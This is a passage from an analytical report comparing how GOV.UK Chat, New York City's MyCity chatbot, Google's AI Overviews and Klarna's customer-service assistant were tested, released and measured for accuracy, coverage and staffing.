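If guidance can answer the question, the software searches GOV.UK for passages with a similar meaning, even if they use different words. It gives more weight to current and authoritative types of document. Engineers have already split the pages into sections and kept the headings with each one, so that a paragraph about an income limit, for example, stays attached to the name of the benefit. In the 2023 version, some questions went unanswered because the relevant page was too long for the model.

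The model then writes an answer under instructions to use only the retrieved guidance and to cite the pages it used. After a second filter checks the answer, the user sees it with links to those pages underneath.

The whole process takes 10.7 seconds on average. Users accepted this delay, but their satisfaction rose when researchers simulated faster answers. The chatbot could feel faster if it displayed each answer as the model wrote it. However, users would then see part of an answer before the second filter had checked all of it, and the team says it would have to redesign some of its safety checks.

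Users made 508 attempts in the two pilots to trick the chatbot into a harmful or inappropriate response, and the team reports that all failed. By the rule of three, the success rate of similar attempts is probably below 0.6%. This assumes that the team noticed every attempt, but a successful one that neither filter recognised could be missing from the count.

### When guidance does not settle the question

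In the web pilot, GOV.UK Chat sometimes gave no answer because of how the user had phrased the question. The team therefore added clarifying questions. If someone asks "When do I have to pay?", the chatbot can ask which tax they mean. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and directs the user to the most relevant guidance. It refuses questions outside government guidance and doesn't give personal advice. It should therefore direct a user who asks whether to retire at 63 to the pension rules without recommending a choice. The team would rather the chatbot give a partial answer, or none, than a misleading one.

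Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, which GOV.UK Chat cannot provide. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (December 2025) described early work on passing users to a department's support staff or AI agent. In the comments on that post, several readers asked for help with their own cases, including tasks that a guidance page cannot do for them, such as changing a phone number or cancelling a visa application.

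Until the handoff exists, these users have to find the right helpline themselves and explain their problem from the beginning. In its launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the government promises that helplines will stay open and says it expects the chatbot to reduce pressure on them. The government will therefore need to know how many callers have already tried the chatbot without success.

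### All topics or a few common ones

GOV.UK Chat's trials limited who could use the chatbot much more than what they could ask about. The web pilot accepted only business questions, but the chatbot could answer any that GOV.UK covered. The released version draws on all published guidance. Nubank, by contrast, launched one common request type at a time.

GOV.UK Chat covers all published guidance, so every improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages, and the team rules out fixes aimed at specific questions. An engineer could correct a bad answer about childcare with a special instruction, but these patches would keep accumulating, and many would soon be out of date because the pages change daily. The team attributes this policy to the chatbot's breadth, but it is also an argument for testing on every topic. Testing this broadly favours general improvements, such as a better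 search, over the patches that a trial confined to childcare might encourage.

People's questions also cut across government departments. Someone who has just had a baby may need guidance from the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department. The chatbot also does much the same task on every topic, finding pages and summarising them. Nubank had more to gain from separating types of request because its assistants needed different tools and permissions for each.

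These are good reasons to develop and test the system on every topic, but they don't require it to answer on all of them from the first day. The team could have measured accuracy separately for each topic, opened those that met the standard for release, and shown ordinary search results for the rest. Demand after the unannounced release was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits, so opening a few topics would have served many users. Mistakes also do more harm on some topics than on others. Someone given a wrong visa rule could lose the right to stay in the country, while a wrong bank holiday date is a nuisance.

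Testing accuracy separately for each topic before release would have required many more graded answers. With 50 graded answers on a topic and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. The team would also have needed graders who knew each subject. Specialists at the tax authority scored answers while the business version was being developed, and other departments would have had to provide similar help. The team would have released common topics first, and might not have released rare ones for years.

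### What 90% accuracy means

The team's accuracy score rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The team credits both its data scientists and better models, but the published figures do not separate the two effects.

Subject experts and automated tools grade the answers. They count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard that GOV.UK applies to its own pages. Many of the failed answers address only part of the question. The team has not published how often the automated tools agree with the experts, a figure needed for the correction that Lee and colleagues set out for LLM judges.

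An incomplete answer can do harm even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a parent asks who can get free childcare, and the answer gives the child's age and the number of hours but leaves out the income limit. A parent who earns too much to qualify could accept a job expecting free childcare. A note about what is missing would reduce the danger, so it would help to publish separate rates for false answers, incomplete answers with such a note, and incomplete answers without one.

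The unannounced release drew 15,000 questions. If all were within scope and the pilot's rates held, the chatbot would have answered 13,200 and left 1,800 unanswered. About 1,300 of the answers, or one in ten, would have fallen short. But the government does not say how many of the questions were within scope. In the app test, reviewers examined 1,338 in-scope questions out of 2,670, so about half were within scope if reviewers examined every in-scope question.

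| | If all 15,000 were in scope | If half were in scope |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope questions | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| Left unanswered | 1,800 | 900 |
| Answers that fall short | 1,320 | 660 |
| Accurate answers | 11,880 | 5,940 |

On either assumption, 79% of in-scope questions receive an accurate answer, since 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792.

Many more answers would fall short if the chatbot took over a substantial part of the helplines' work. According to the launch press release, government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and research suggests that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. At the same rates, 50,000 questions a day would produce 4,400 answers a day that fall short, more than three times the total for the seven weeks. An accuracy rate that is acceptable in a small release may therefore be too low for a larger one.

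Users were not clearly more satisfied after the chatbot became more accurate. In the follow-up survey of app users, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023. But only 45 people answered, so the margin of error is about 14 points and the survey could easily have missed a real change. Expectations may also have risen as people got used to better chatbots. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy, because users often can't tell when an answer is incomplete.

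### Warnings as a safeguard

GOV.UK Chat relies on users to check its answers. In the 2023 test, some people dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) lists other misconceptions found in later research. Some users thought that answers would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, and others believed that they would spot any mistake.

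The designers first put a short warning on the start page and then gave it a page of its own, but neither worked well enough. They replaced it with a series of timed messages that users had to acknowledge before asking anything. Just under 80% of research participants then understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. This was much higher than before, although the researchers had also changed the wording of the question.

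The app now uses three short screens to explain the chatbot's purpose, its mistakes and the use of conversation data. The links below each answer make checking easier, but a thorough check still requires reading the linked page, which the chatbot was meant to make unnecessary. Many people will presumably skip this step. The warnings are fair to users, but they cannot replace accuracy, especially on topics where a mistake has serious consequences.

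### New York opens its chatbot to everyone

New York City's chatbot went live in September 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). Eric Adams, then the mayor, presented it in October. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 web pages. The city called it a beta, or trial version, but anyone could use it.

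On 29 March 2024, the news outlet The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY published an investigation of the New York City chatbot's answers. The chatbot had told them that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that businesses could refuse cash, and that landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, apart from rare exceptions for vouchers. Quartz received the correct answer when it asked about rental assistance, so checking that question only once could have missed the fault.

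The city kept the chatbot online. Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Adams admitted its answers were "wrong in some areas" but argued that it needed real use to improve. One of his advisers compared it to the early days of the online map service MapQuest, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). In a statement in Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024), the city's technology office said that the site already labelled the chatbot as a pilot and told users to check its answers, and that thousands of people had received timely and accurate information.

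Real questions reveal faults that internal tests miss, as Adams said. But the British team collected real questions from invited users, whom it could warn and survey, without exposing every business owner to the faults. At a panel that same March, New York's commissioner for small businesses had said that a government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time".

After the investigation, the city displayed a more prominent warning not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, the answer was yes. The city had apparently put the warning on the page but not in the model's instructions.

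Los Angeles had chosen a more limited design. Its chatbots did not use LLMs, and staff closely curated their content, as the city's chief information officer explained in Fortune (2024). Such a chatbot can't make up a rule about tips, but it is likely to handle unexpected wording poorly, as Yelp's old bot did.

New York later improved some answers and seems to have restricted the questions its chatbot would accept, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). But in March 2025 the city extended the chatbot from business matters to the general enquiries that its 311 information service handles, such as parking and rubbish collection.

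### The audit and the city's defence

The New York City Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, examined MyCity in 2025 and found that the chatbot often refused questions it should have answered. When people asked about rubbish collection, business licences or cash assistance, it sometimes replied that it knew only about New York City government topics. That reply is worse than "I don't know" because it suggests that the city does not provide the service.

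The technology office's weekly report listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had failed to answer 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. The audit doesn't explain how the office chose the 48 questions, so the result cannot be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 88% answer rate.

Small changes in wording also affected the chatbot's answers. It had no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but it answered in detail when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". "NYC" and "nyc" also produced different responses. The auditors warned that this could particularly affect people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language. The chatbot could also refuse a question the first time and answer it fully when asked again.

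Testers have to repeat and rephrase their questions to find such faults. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in five, a single attempt has a 20% chance of revealing the fault, while ten independent attempts have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

The technology office rejected the criticism in a reply that the New York City Comptroller (2025) published with the audit. The office put the chatbot's accuracy at 95–99%, with almost no invented answers. It accused the auditors of relying on isolated examples and cited its weekly reviews and its own attempts to find weaknesses. It also argued that an LLM will always give somewhat different answers to the same question.

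Part of this defence is fair. Journalists and auditors look for failures, so their examples do not show how often the chatbot was wrong, and the auditors acknowledged that their test results could not be generalised to all questions. But a low average error rate is not very reassuring if the errors include telling employers to take their workers' tips.

The auditors also disputed how the office had calculated the chatbot's accuracy. The office had divided by the number of prompts labelled "Q&R", which evidently left out some of the questions people had asked. Using all the questions, the auditors calculated an accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "Room for Improvement".

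The auditors and the office also disagreed about user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 users clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down", 50 of them "thumbs down". The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the office reported about 2.25%, which is close to 50 divided by 2,200. The office's figure counts everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied, while the auditors' figure covers only the 3% who responded, and unhappy users may be more likely to click. Neither figure shows how many users were satisfied, which a short survey of randomly chosen users could have estimated.

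### Closure in 2026

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026 and announced that month that he would close the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February, the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its main website.

A new administration closed the chatbot to save money, prompted by press coverage. Mamdani acknowledged that the saving was tiny beside the city's $12 billion budget gap. The technology office had told the auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta. It did not publish how accurate the chatbot had to be for the trial to succeed, or a rule for when to end the trial, so the chatbot remained a public trial for more than two years.

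In August 2026, after the closure, a state audit found that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on government use of AI, according to McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. In October, the Mamdani administration proposed requiring companies that use automated customer service to disclose it and let customers talk to a person, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. The systems would also have to avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information.

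### What each government measured before opening access

| | GOV.UK Chat | New York's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Opened to all intended users | March 2026 | September 2023 |
| Subjects at that point | All GOV.UK guidance | Running a business in the city |
| Evidence from before the release | Expert grading, surveys and pilots with more than 10,000 users | A one-page summary of testing in 2023 |
| Accuracy known before the release | 90% | Not published |
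| Accuracy reported after the release | Same level as in the app test, with no new figure | 95–99% according to the city, 84.8–92.7% in the auditors' recalculation for August 2025 |

The accuracy figures cannot be used to rank the two chatbots because GOV.UK's graders failed incomplete answers, while New York left out answers that needed improvement. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rate across all in-scope questions is 79%, lower than the auditors' figures for New York, but the difference may only reflect stricter grading.

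The evidence from before the release is easier to compare. The auditors could not tell from New York's one-page summary whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The British team had graded answers at each stage since 2023, and it required each change to improve at least one of six qualities, such as factual accuracy and completeness, without making the others worse. This rule prevents the slow decline that Airbnb's fixed gates would have allowed. But the team has not published a preset minimum accuracy for release, so outsiders can't tell whether 90% met a target or was the best score available.

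New York City's chatbot covered fewer subjects than GOV.UK Chat, but this did not protect its users. Business owners ask about wages, tenancies and licences, and a wrong answer can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. The city had not shown that the chatbot was accurate on the subjects it covered, and had opened it to everyone. In the same autumn, the British team found that GOV.UK Chat was not accurate enough, but only invited users had access to it at that point.

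The British approach also made most people wait more than two years for a tool that could have saved them time. Many were not relying only on official pages in the meantime. The launch announcement cites figures from the communications regulator Ofcom showing that 54% of adults say they use AI tools, and that many more read AI-generated summaries in web search. The team says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, though it publishes no scores for them. If that was already true before 2026, an earlier release would have given some people better answers than they got elsewhere. The team could have tested this during the web pilot by putting the same questions to the consumer assistants and grading the answers by the same standard.

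## Google Search: deciding which queries receive an AI answer

Google shows AI answers to people who have only typed a search, whereas users of GOV.UK Chat and New York's chatbot had chosen to open a chatbot. These answers, called AI Overviews, are short texts that one of Google's Gemini models writes from web pages. They appear above the ordinary results, usually with links to the pages they cite. Google uses software to decide, for each query, whether to show an overview, while Nubank set its coverage by request type. If no overview is shown, the user still gets the ordinary results, which are an unusually good fallback because they appear at once and need no staff.

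Google said in a March 2025 document that an overview should appear only if it adds something that Search does not already offer and Google has high confidence in its quality. Google tries to withhold overviews on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may withhold them on breaking news. It does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders have to infer them by submitting thousands of queries. Users cannot switch overviews off, but they can select a "Web" filter after each search to see only links, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

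### A wide launch with fewer answers per search

Google began with an opt-in trial called the Search Generative Experience in 2023. The trial answered almost any search, according to 9to5Google (2024), but AI Overviews seemed rarer when Google launched them in the United States in May 2024. Google had become more selective about queries, but it widened the audience. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reports that the launch would reach hundreds of millions of people by the following week.

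Within days, users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One overview recommended eating rocks, and another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google's *AI Overviews*, a post of 30 May 2024, explains what went wrong and says that many of the screenshots were fake, including those with dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars.

The rocks answer was a response to "How many rocks should I eat?", a question that practically nobody had asked before. Few web pages discuss it seriously, a gap that Google calls a "data void". A geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website, so the overview repeated the joke and linked to that page. The glue answer came from a joke on a discussion forum that the model treated as advice. In a small number of other cases, the model misinterpreted the language of a page.

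Google made more than a dozen changes and described some of them. Several made overviews appear for fewer queries. Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries and stopped showing overviews for them, added restrictions for queries where overviews had not proved helpful, and tightened the rules for health queries. Other changes limited the use of satire and forum posts in overviews where these could mislead. A query affected only by these source limits still gets an overview, so their success depends on the model finding better material.

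### Why the tests missed the rocks

Before launch, Google's staff tried to provoke bad answers, graded answers to samples of typical queries, and ran overviews on a share of live searches. Overall, the overviews were as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that displays a passage from a web page above the results.

A sample of typical queries contains few unusual ones. If one search in a million produced an absurd overview, a test of 100,000 searches would have less than a 10% chance of including one, while a billion searches would produce about 1,000. A single screenshot can show the mistake to millions of people. The rocks question was even harder to catch because nobody had asked it before, so it could not appear in a sample of past searches.

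Rare queries are also more likely to go wrong. A joke on one page has little influence when many good pages answer the same question, but if the joke is the only page on a subject, the model has nothing to compare it with. The launch also changed what people searched for, and Google saw new nonsensical queries that seemed designed to produce errors. Sampling more ordinary searches would not have helped much with these. Google could have withheld the overview from any query with few reliable pages, even if nobody had tested that exact question.

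Google still sometimes shows AI answers for searches that ordinary results would serve better. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, describes overviews that misinterpreted searches for single words such as "ignore" and "remember". A search for "you mean a lot to me" produced a reply that seemed flirtatious.

### Wider coverage in 2025 and 2026

For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 to separate changes at Google from changes in what people search for. AI Overviews appeared in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 countries and territories in 2025, though not in France, Turkey or China. In the United States, the share of these queries with an overview rose from 42% to 67%. The share of shopping queries with an overview was 5% across the original seven countries in 2024 and more than tripled by 2025.

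Google shows AI answers about equally often for Chinese and English queries. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports AI overviews for 97.6% of about 500 Chinese queries and 97.0% of about 500 English ones. Baidu, the Chinese search engine, gave AI answers to 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones.

Other measurements vary widely because researchers used different queries. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested several collections of queries in December 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) submitted health questions in September.

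| Queries | Date | Share with an overview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative searches by real users | December 2025 | 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Product names and keywords from Amazon | December 2025 | 17.4% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Questions about the same kinds of product | December 2025 | 92% | Grossman and colleagues |
| What a named US politician is known for | December 2025 | 93.8% | Grossman and colleagues |
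| Trending searches | December 2025 | 8.1% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Trending searches | March–April 2026 | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Trending searches phrased as questions | March–April 2026 | 64.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Detailed health questions | September 2026 | 96.4% | Agnoli and colleagues |

The 51.5% figure is the best guide to ordinary use. The rows cannot be compared to find a trend over time, since even the two sets of trending searches differ.

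Questions receive overviews far more often than other searches, but the wording explains only part of this. Grossman and colleagues reduced 1,000 questions to keywords, such as changing "when was the first cell phone call made" to "first cell phone call". The share with an overview fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%. Among trending searches, the gap between questions and other searches was 55 percentage points, so most of that gap probably comes from what people wanted to know. Someone who types a football team's name may want its website or the latest score, while someone who asks why a player left usually wants an explanation.

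### News: fresh stories and settled facts

In 2024, Google said that it aimed not to show overviews for hard news. Its 2025 document says only that they may not appear for current events. Grossman and colleagues found overviews for 4.8% of searches that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% of older ones, which is consistent with a policy of caution about fresh stories.

The exclusion is far from complete. Google answered most trending questions, and it showed overviews more often than usual on two of the busiest days in Xu and colleagues' data, with rates of 22.3% on the day of the Oscars and 32.1% on the day of the Artemis II Moon launch. Questions about individual politicians nearly always produced an overview, but only 7.5% of trending political searches did. This suggests that Google's software responds more to how new a story is than to how sensitive it is.

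One of the few overviews on trending searches in December repeated the mistake behind the rocks answer. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an overview declared Paul the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account supported the claim. The search was common that day, which shows that popularity alone does not make a query safe. No reliable page can give the result of an event that has not happened yet, so ordinary links would have been the better response.

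### Health: two phrases withdrawn, most questions still answered

Google restricted AI overviews on some health queries but never banned them on all. In the seven countries with overviews in 2024, Aral and colleagues found them on 51% of health queries but only 1% of Covid queries. By 2025, the worldwide figure for Covid was 66%. They link the change to the Trump administration's reversal of US policy on misinformation in January 2025. But two measurements a year apart cannot show when or why Google changed its rules, and overviews also became more common on every other topic.

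In January 2026, after a Guardian investigation, Google withdrew some AI overviews that listed "normal" results for liver tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Google removes some of its AI summaries* explains that people with serious liver disease could think their results were normal and skip follow-up care. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) names the two searches that lost their overviews, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests".

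Slightly reworded queries could still produce an overview, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context. In 2024, it had said that it preferred changes that help broad sets of queries to fixing queries one by one. The liver withdrawals look like fixes to individual queries. They protect people who type those exact words, but patients can ask about a blood test in hundreds of ways. A stop rule for a whole request type, like T-Tech's for its clusters, would have removed overviews for all questions about normal test ranges until Google corrected them.

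By September, Agnoli and colleagues were getting overviews for 96.4% of their health questions. Sources were missing from 6.4% of overviews for low-risk questions and 17.6% of those for high-risk ones, although the difference was smaller among short questions. Readers therefore often had no direct way to check the answer. If Google's confidence requirement worked well, the software should have fallen back to ordinary results more often as questions became harder and sources scarcer.

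Children also see these answers. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts and rated both overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, an "unacceptable risk". Google disputed the report (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*). According to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, AI Mode was better than overviews at detecting some kinds of crisis, so Google may already have a better safeguard that it could add to overviews.

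### A wrong answer and an unsupported one

Testing whether an answer is true is different from testing whether its cited pages support it. The rocks answer was wrong even though the page it cited supported it, and an answer can also be right without support from its cited pages. In one of Agnoli and colleagues' examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended. The advice was therefore unsupported, whether or not it is medically right.

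Oumi, an AI software company, tested both for the New York Times. It searched Google for 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA, a set that OpenAI built with known answers. One LLM judged whether the overview answered the question correctly, and another checked each claim against the cited text. Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, when they used Gemini 3.

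Over the same period, the share of correct answers that readers could not fully verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. With Gemini 3, 39% of overviews were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. An overview with ten supported claims and one unsupported claim does not count as fully supported, even if the unsupported claim is a minor detail.

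Google told The Deep View that the study had "serious holes" (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). It objected that one AI had graded another, that SimpleQA contains many errors, and that SimpleQA's questions do not resemble real searches. Oumi replied that people had checked a sample of the judges' decisions, and that Gemini models' scores differ by no more than about three points on a corrected version of the question set. This reasonably answers the objection about errors in the questions, although one of the human checks covered only 25 overviews. It does not answer the objection about real searches. SimpleQA questions are deliberately hard, so the 9% error rate may overstate how often overviews are wrong in everyday searches.

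Oumi's method could have made overviews look worse in two other ways. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlight, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page would fail. Oumi also repeated a search several times when it produced no overview. If Google's software had withheld the first answer because of low confidence, repeating the search partly undid that decision.

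Xu and colleagues used searches closer to real use to check whether the cited pages supported the overviews. They divided 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had an LLM compare each claim with the full text of all the pages its overview cited. They found support for 89.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned another 7.0%, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. One overview said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

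These results are evidence against Google's statement that overviews show only information "backed up by top web results". Nearly 30% of the websites cited did not appear on the first page of results. But the 11% figure for unsupported claims is probably too high, because the researchers could not read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed before the researchers saved the pages. Google's objection to AI graders is weaker here because human reviewers agreed with the LLM on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

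### How accurate are the health answers?

Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, in which doctors have written separate marking criteria for each question. An LLM awarded points for what a good answer should contain and deducted them for harmful or misleading content. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, a score lowered by omissions as well as errors. They earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness, and most of the lost accuracy points also came from missing content.

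More worryingly, doctors had listed false or potentially harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews contained at least one. For example, an overview might suggest blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. For the 413 emergency questions, 94.9% of overviews recommended care with suitable urgency, and about 21 did not.

Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages gave poor support for the statements in AI overviews. Their automated checker found support for 47.1% of the statements with readable citations, but it was stricter than human reviewers. After a correction similar to the one Lee and colleagues recommend for LLM judges, the estimate was 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues used simpler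 searches and accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages attached to each statement.

Google's complaint about unrealistic questions applies to this test too. Half the questions were longer than 31 words, and the marking criteria were designed for longer answers than overviews give. The main results held when the researchers kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer, but these are still detailed for a search engine.

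Overviews supported by their sources were no more accurate than unsupported ones, and those with no sources scored about as well as the rest. The model may be answering largely from what it learned in training and making little use of the linked pages. Links are a poor sign that a health answer is right, and Google could not make its answers safe just by requiring citations.

### Links that fewer people open

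When Google shows an overview, the ordinary results remain below it for readers who doubt the answer, but many people do not use them. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also found, in browsing data from March 2025, that people were more likely to end their session after seeing an overview, though some had presumably found what they needed. The same paper notes that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

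AI Mode gives links an even smaller role, because AI generates the results page itself. The *AI Overviews* article on Kris Yotam's wiki dates AI Mode's first tests to March 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Google was testing overviews that expand into a fuller, AI Mode-style answer without a click. Google said this happens for topics where its systems judge it most useful. The expanded answer pushes the ordinary results much further down the page.

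However, AI answers can save people time. Aral and colleagues describe two experiments in which search tools built on LLMs halved the time people needed for a task. When the model was right, these people were about as accurate as those using ordinary search, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Showing an overview therefore makes sense where errors are rare and do little harm. Where an error could harm someone, saving a few minutes doesn't justify the risk, and ordinary results are already available. Errors can also hurt Google, which a German court held liable in June 2026 for false answers in overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

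### A small error rate at Google's volume

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, about 14 billion a day. The number of wrong overviews is

wrong overviews = searches × share with an overview × error rate

Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumes that half of all searches produce an overview, which is close to Grossman and colleagues' 51.5%, and uses Oumi's error rate of 9%. That gives 225 billion wrong overviews a year, or 616 million a day (about 26 million an hour). TechSpot reports more than 57 million an hour, which matches an error rate of 10% and an overview on every search.

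| Error rate | Wrong overviews a day, if half of searches have one |
|---|---|
| 9% | 616 million |
| 1% | 68 million |
| 0.1% | 7 million |

The first row is uncertain because it applies the error rate on hard factual questions to every kind of search. The true rate could be much lower, but even 0.1% would mean millions of wrong answers a day. Most, such as a wrong release date for a film, would do little harm.

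Wider coverage can also offset an improvement in accuracy. If overviews appear on 42% of searches and are right 85% of the time, 6.3 of every 100 searches produce a wrong overview. If coverage rises to 67% and accuracy to 91%, the number of wrong overviews falls only to 6.0, while the number of correct ones rises from 36 to 61. These percentages are real, but they come from different tests and periods.

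In 2024, Google reported finding fewer than one content policy violation per 7 million unique queries with an overview. These violations include obscene or potentially harmful overviews but not ordinary factual errors, so the rate cannot be compared with Oumi's 9%. If the rate held at today's volume, and for repeated searches as well as unique ones, there could still be up to about 1,000 violations a day.

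## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: how many human staff to keep as the fallback

Unlike Google, a company that falls back to people has to employ them, and it often decides how many to keep before it knows how many requests its assistant will resolve. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank have both admitted mistakes. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, froze recruitment as its assistant took over customer chats. Commonwealth Bank, the biggest bank in Australia, announced job cuts after introducing a voice bot.

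### Klarna's first month

In February 2024, Klarna published results from the first month of an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reports that the assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of all customer service chats, and did what Klarna considered the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction matched that of human agents. The assistant was already working in 23 markets and more than 35 languages.

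Customers could use Klarna's assistant for anything from refunds to financial advice. According to HubSpot's *What Klarna’s AI Assistant Accomplished*, it took the straightforward requests, and human agents remained available. Klarna did not break down the 2.3 million conversations by type or say how many ended with a human. It also did not describe a randomised comparison. Staff may have had the harder chats, so Klarna's satisfaction scores have the same weakness as Nubank's.

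The published figures allow a rough check of the 700-agent figure. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. At 11 minutes each, they would have needed more than 2,600 agents. The 11 minutes may include time the customer spent waiting, agents often handle several chats at once, and simple chats are shorter than average. Each of these would narrow the gap between 700 and 2,600.

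The assistant did not take a third of chats, about 1.15 million a month. Handling these requires about 350 people if each chat takes 2.9 minutes of an agent's time, and about 1,300 if each takes 11 minutes. A company therefore can't work out how many agents it still needs from only the number its assistant replaces.

Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million in 2024, or about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant had already changed how the company hired, to the disadvantage of non-engineers. Klarna had also laid off about 700 employees in 2022, but TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* explains that the matching number is a coincidence.

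### A reversal or a change in the mix?

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight when organising customer service and that quality had suffered. Klarna began a pilot to recruit remote customer service staff on flexible schedules. Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a human.

Critics saw this as proof that Klarna had replaced people too quickly. Klarna kept the assistant and presented the move as an investment in better human service alongside it. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, 22% more than in 2024, and had saved it $60 million.

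These figures are more consistent with Klarna adjusting its mix of AI and human staff than with a reversal, since the assistant was doing more work after the renewed hiring than before it. They don't show that the assistant was handling a larger share of requests, because the number of agents it replaces also rises when customers send more requests. But the critics are right about quality. Siemiatkowski later described a decline that wasn't apparent in the 2024 announcement, which reported equal satisfaction and fewer repeat enquiries. Quality may have fallen after the announcement, or it may have fallen for the customers who needed a human, whose chats would have little effect on the overall average.

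Klarna was more cautious with its next assistant, which can shop, make bookings and arrange returns through WhatsApp and iMessage. According to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026), the company gave it to a small group of users on 17 November 2026 and opened the waiting list announced in Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). Starting with a small group makes sense because the assistant can spend customers' money.

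### Commonwealth Bank cuts 45 roles and restores them

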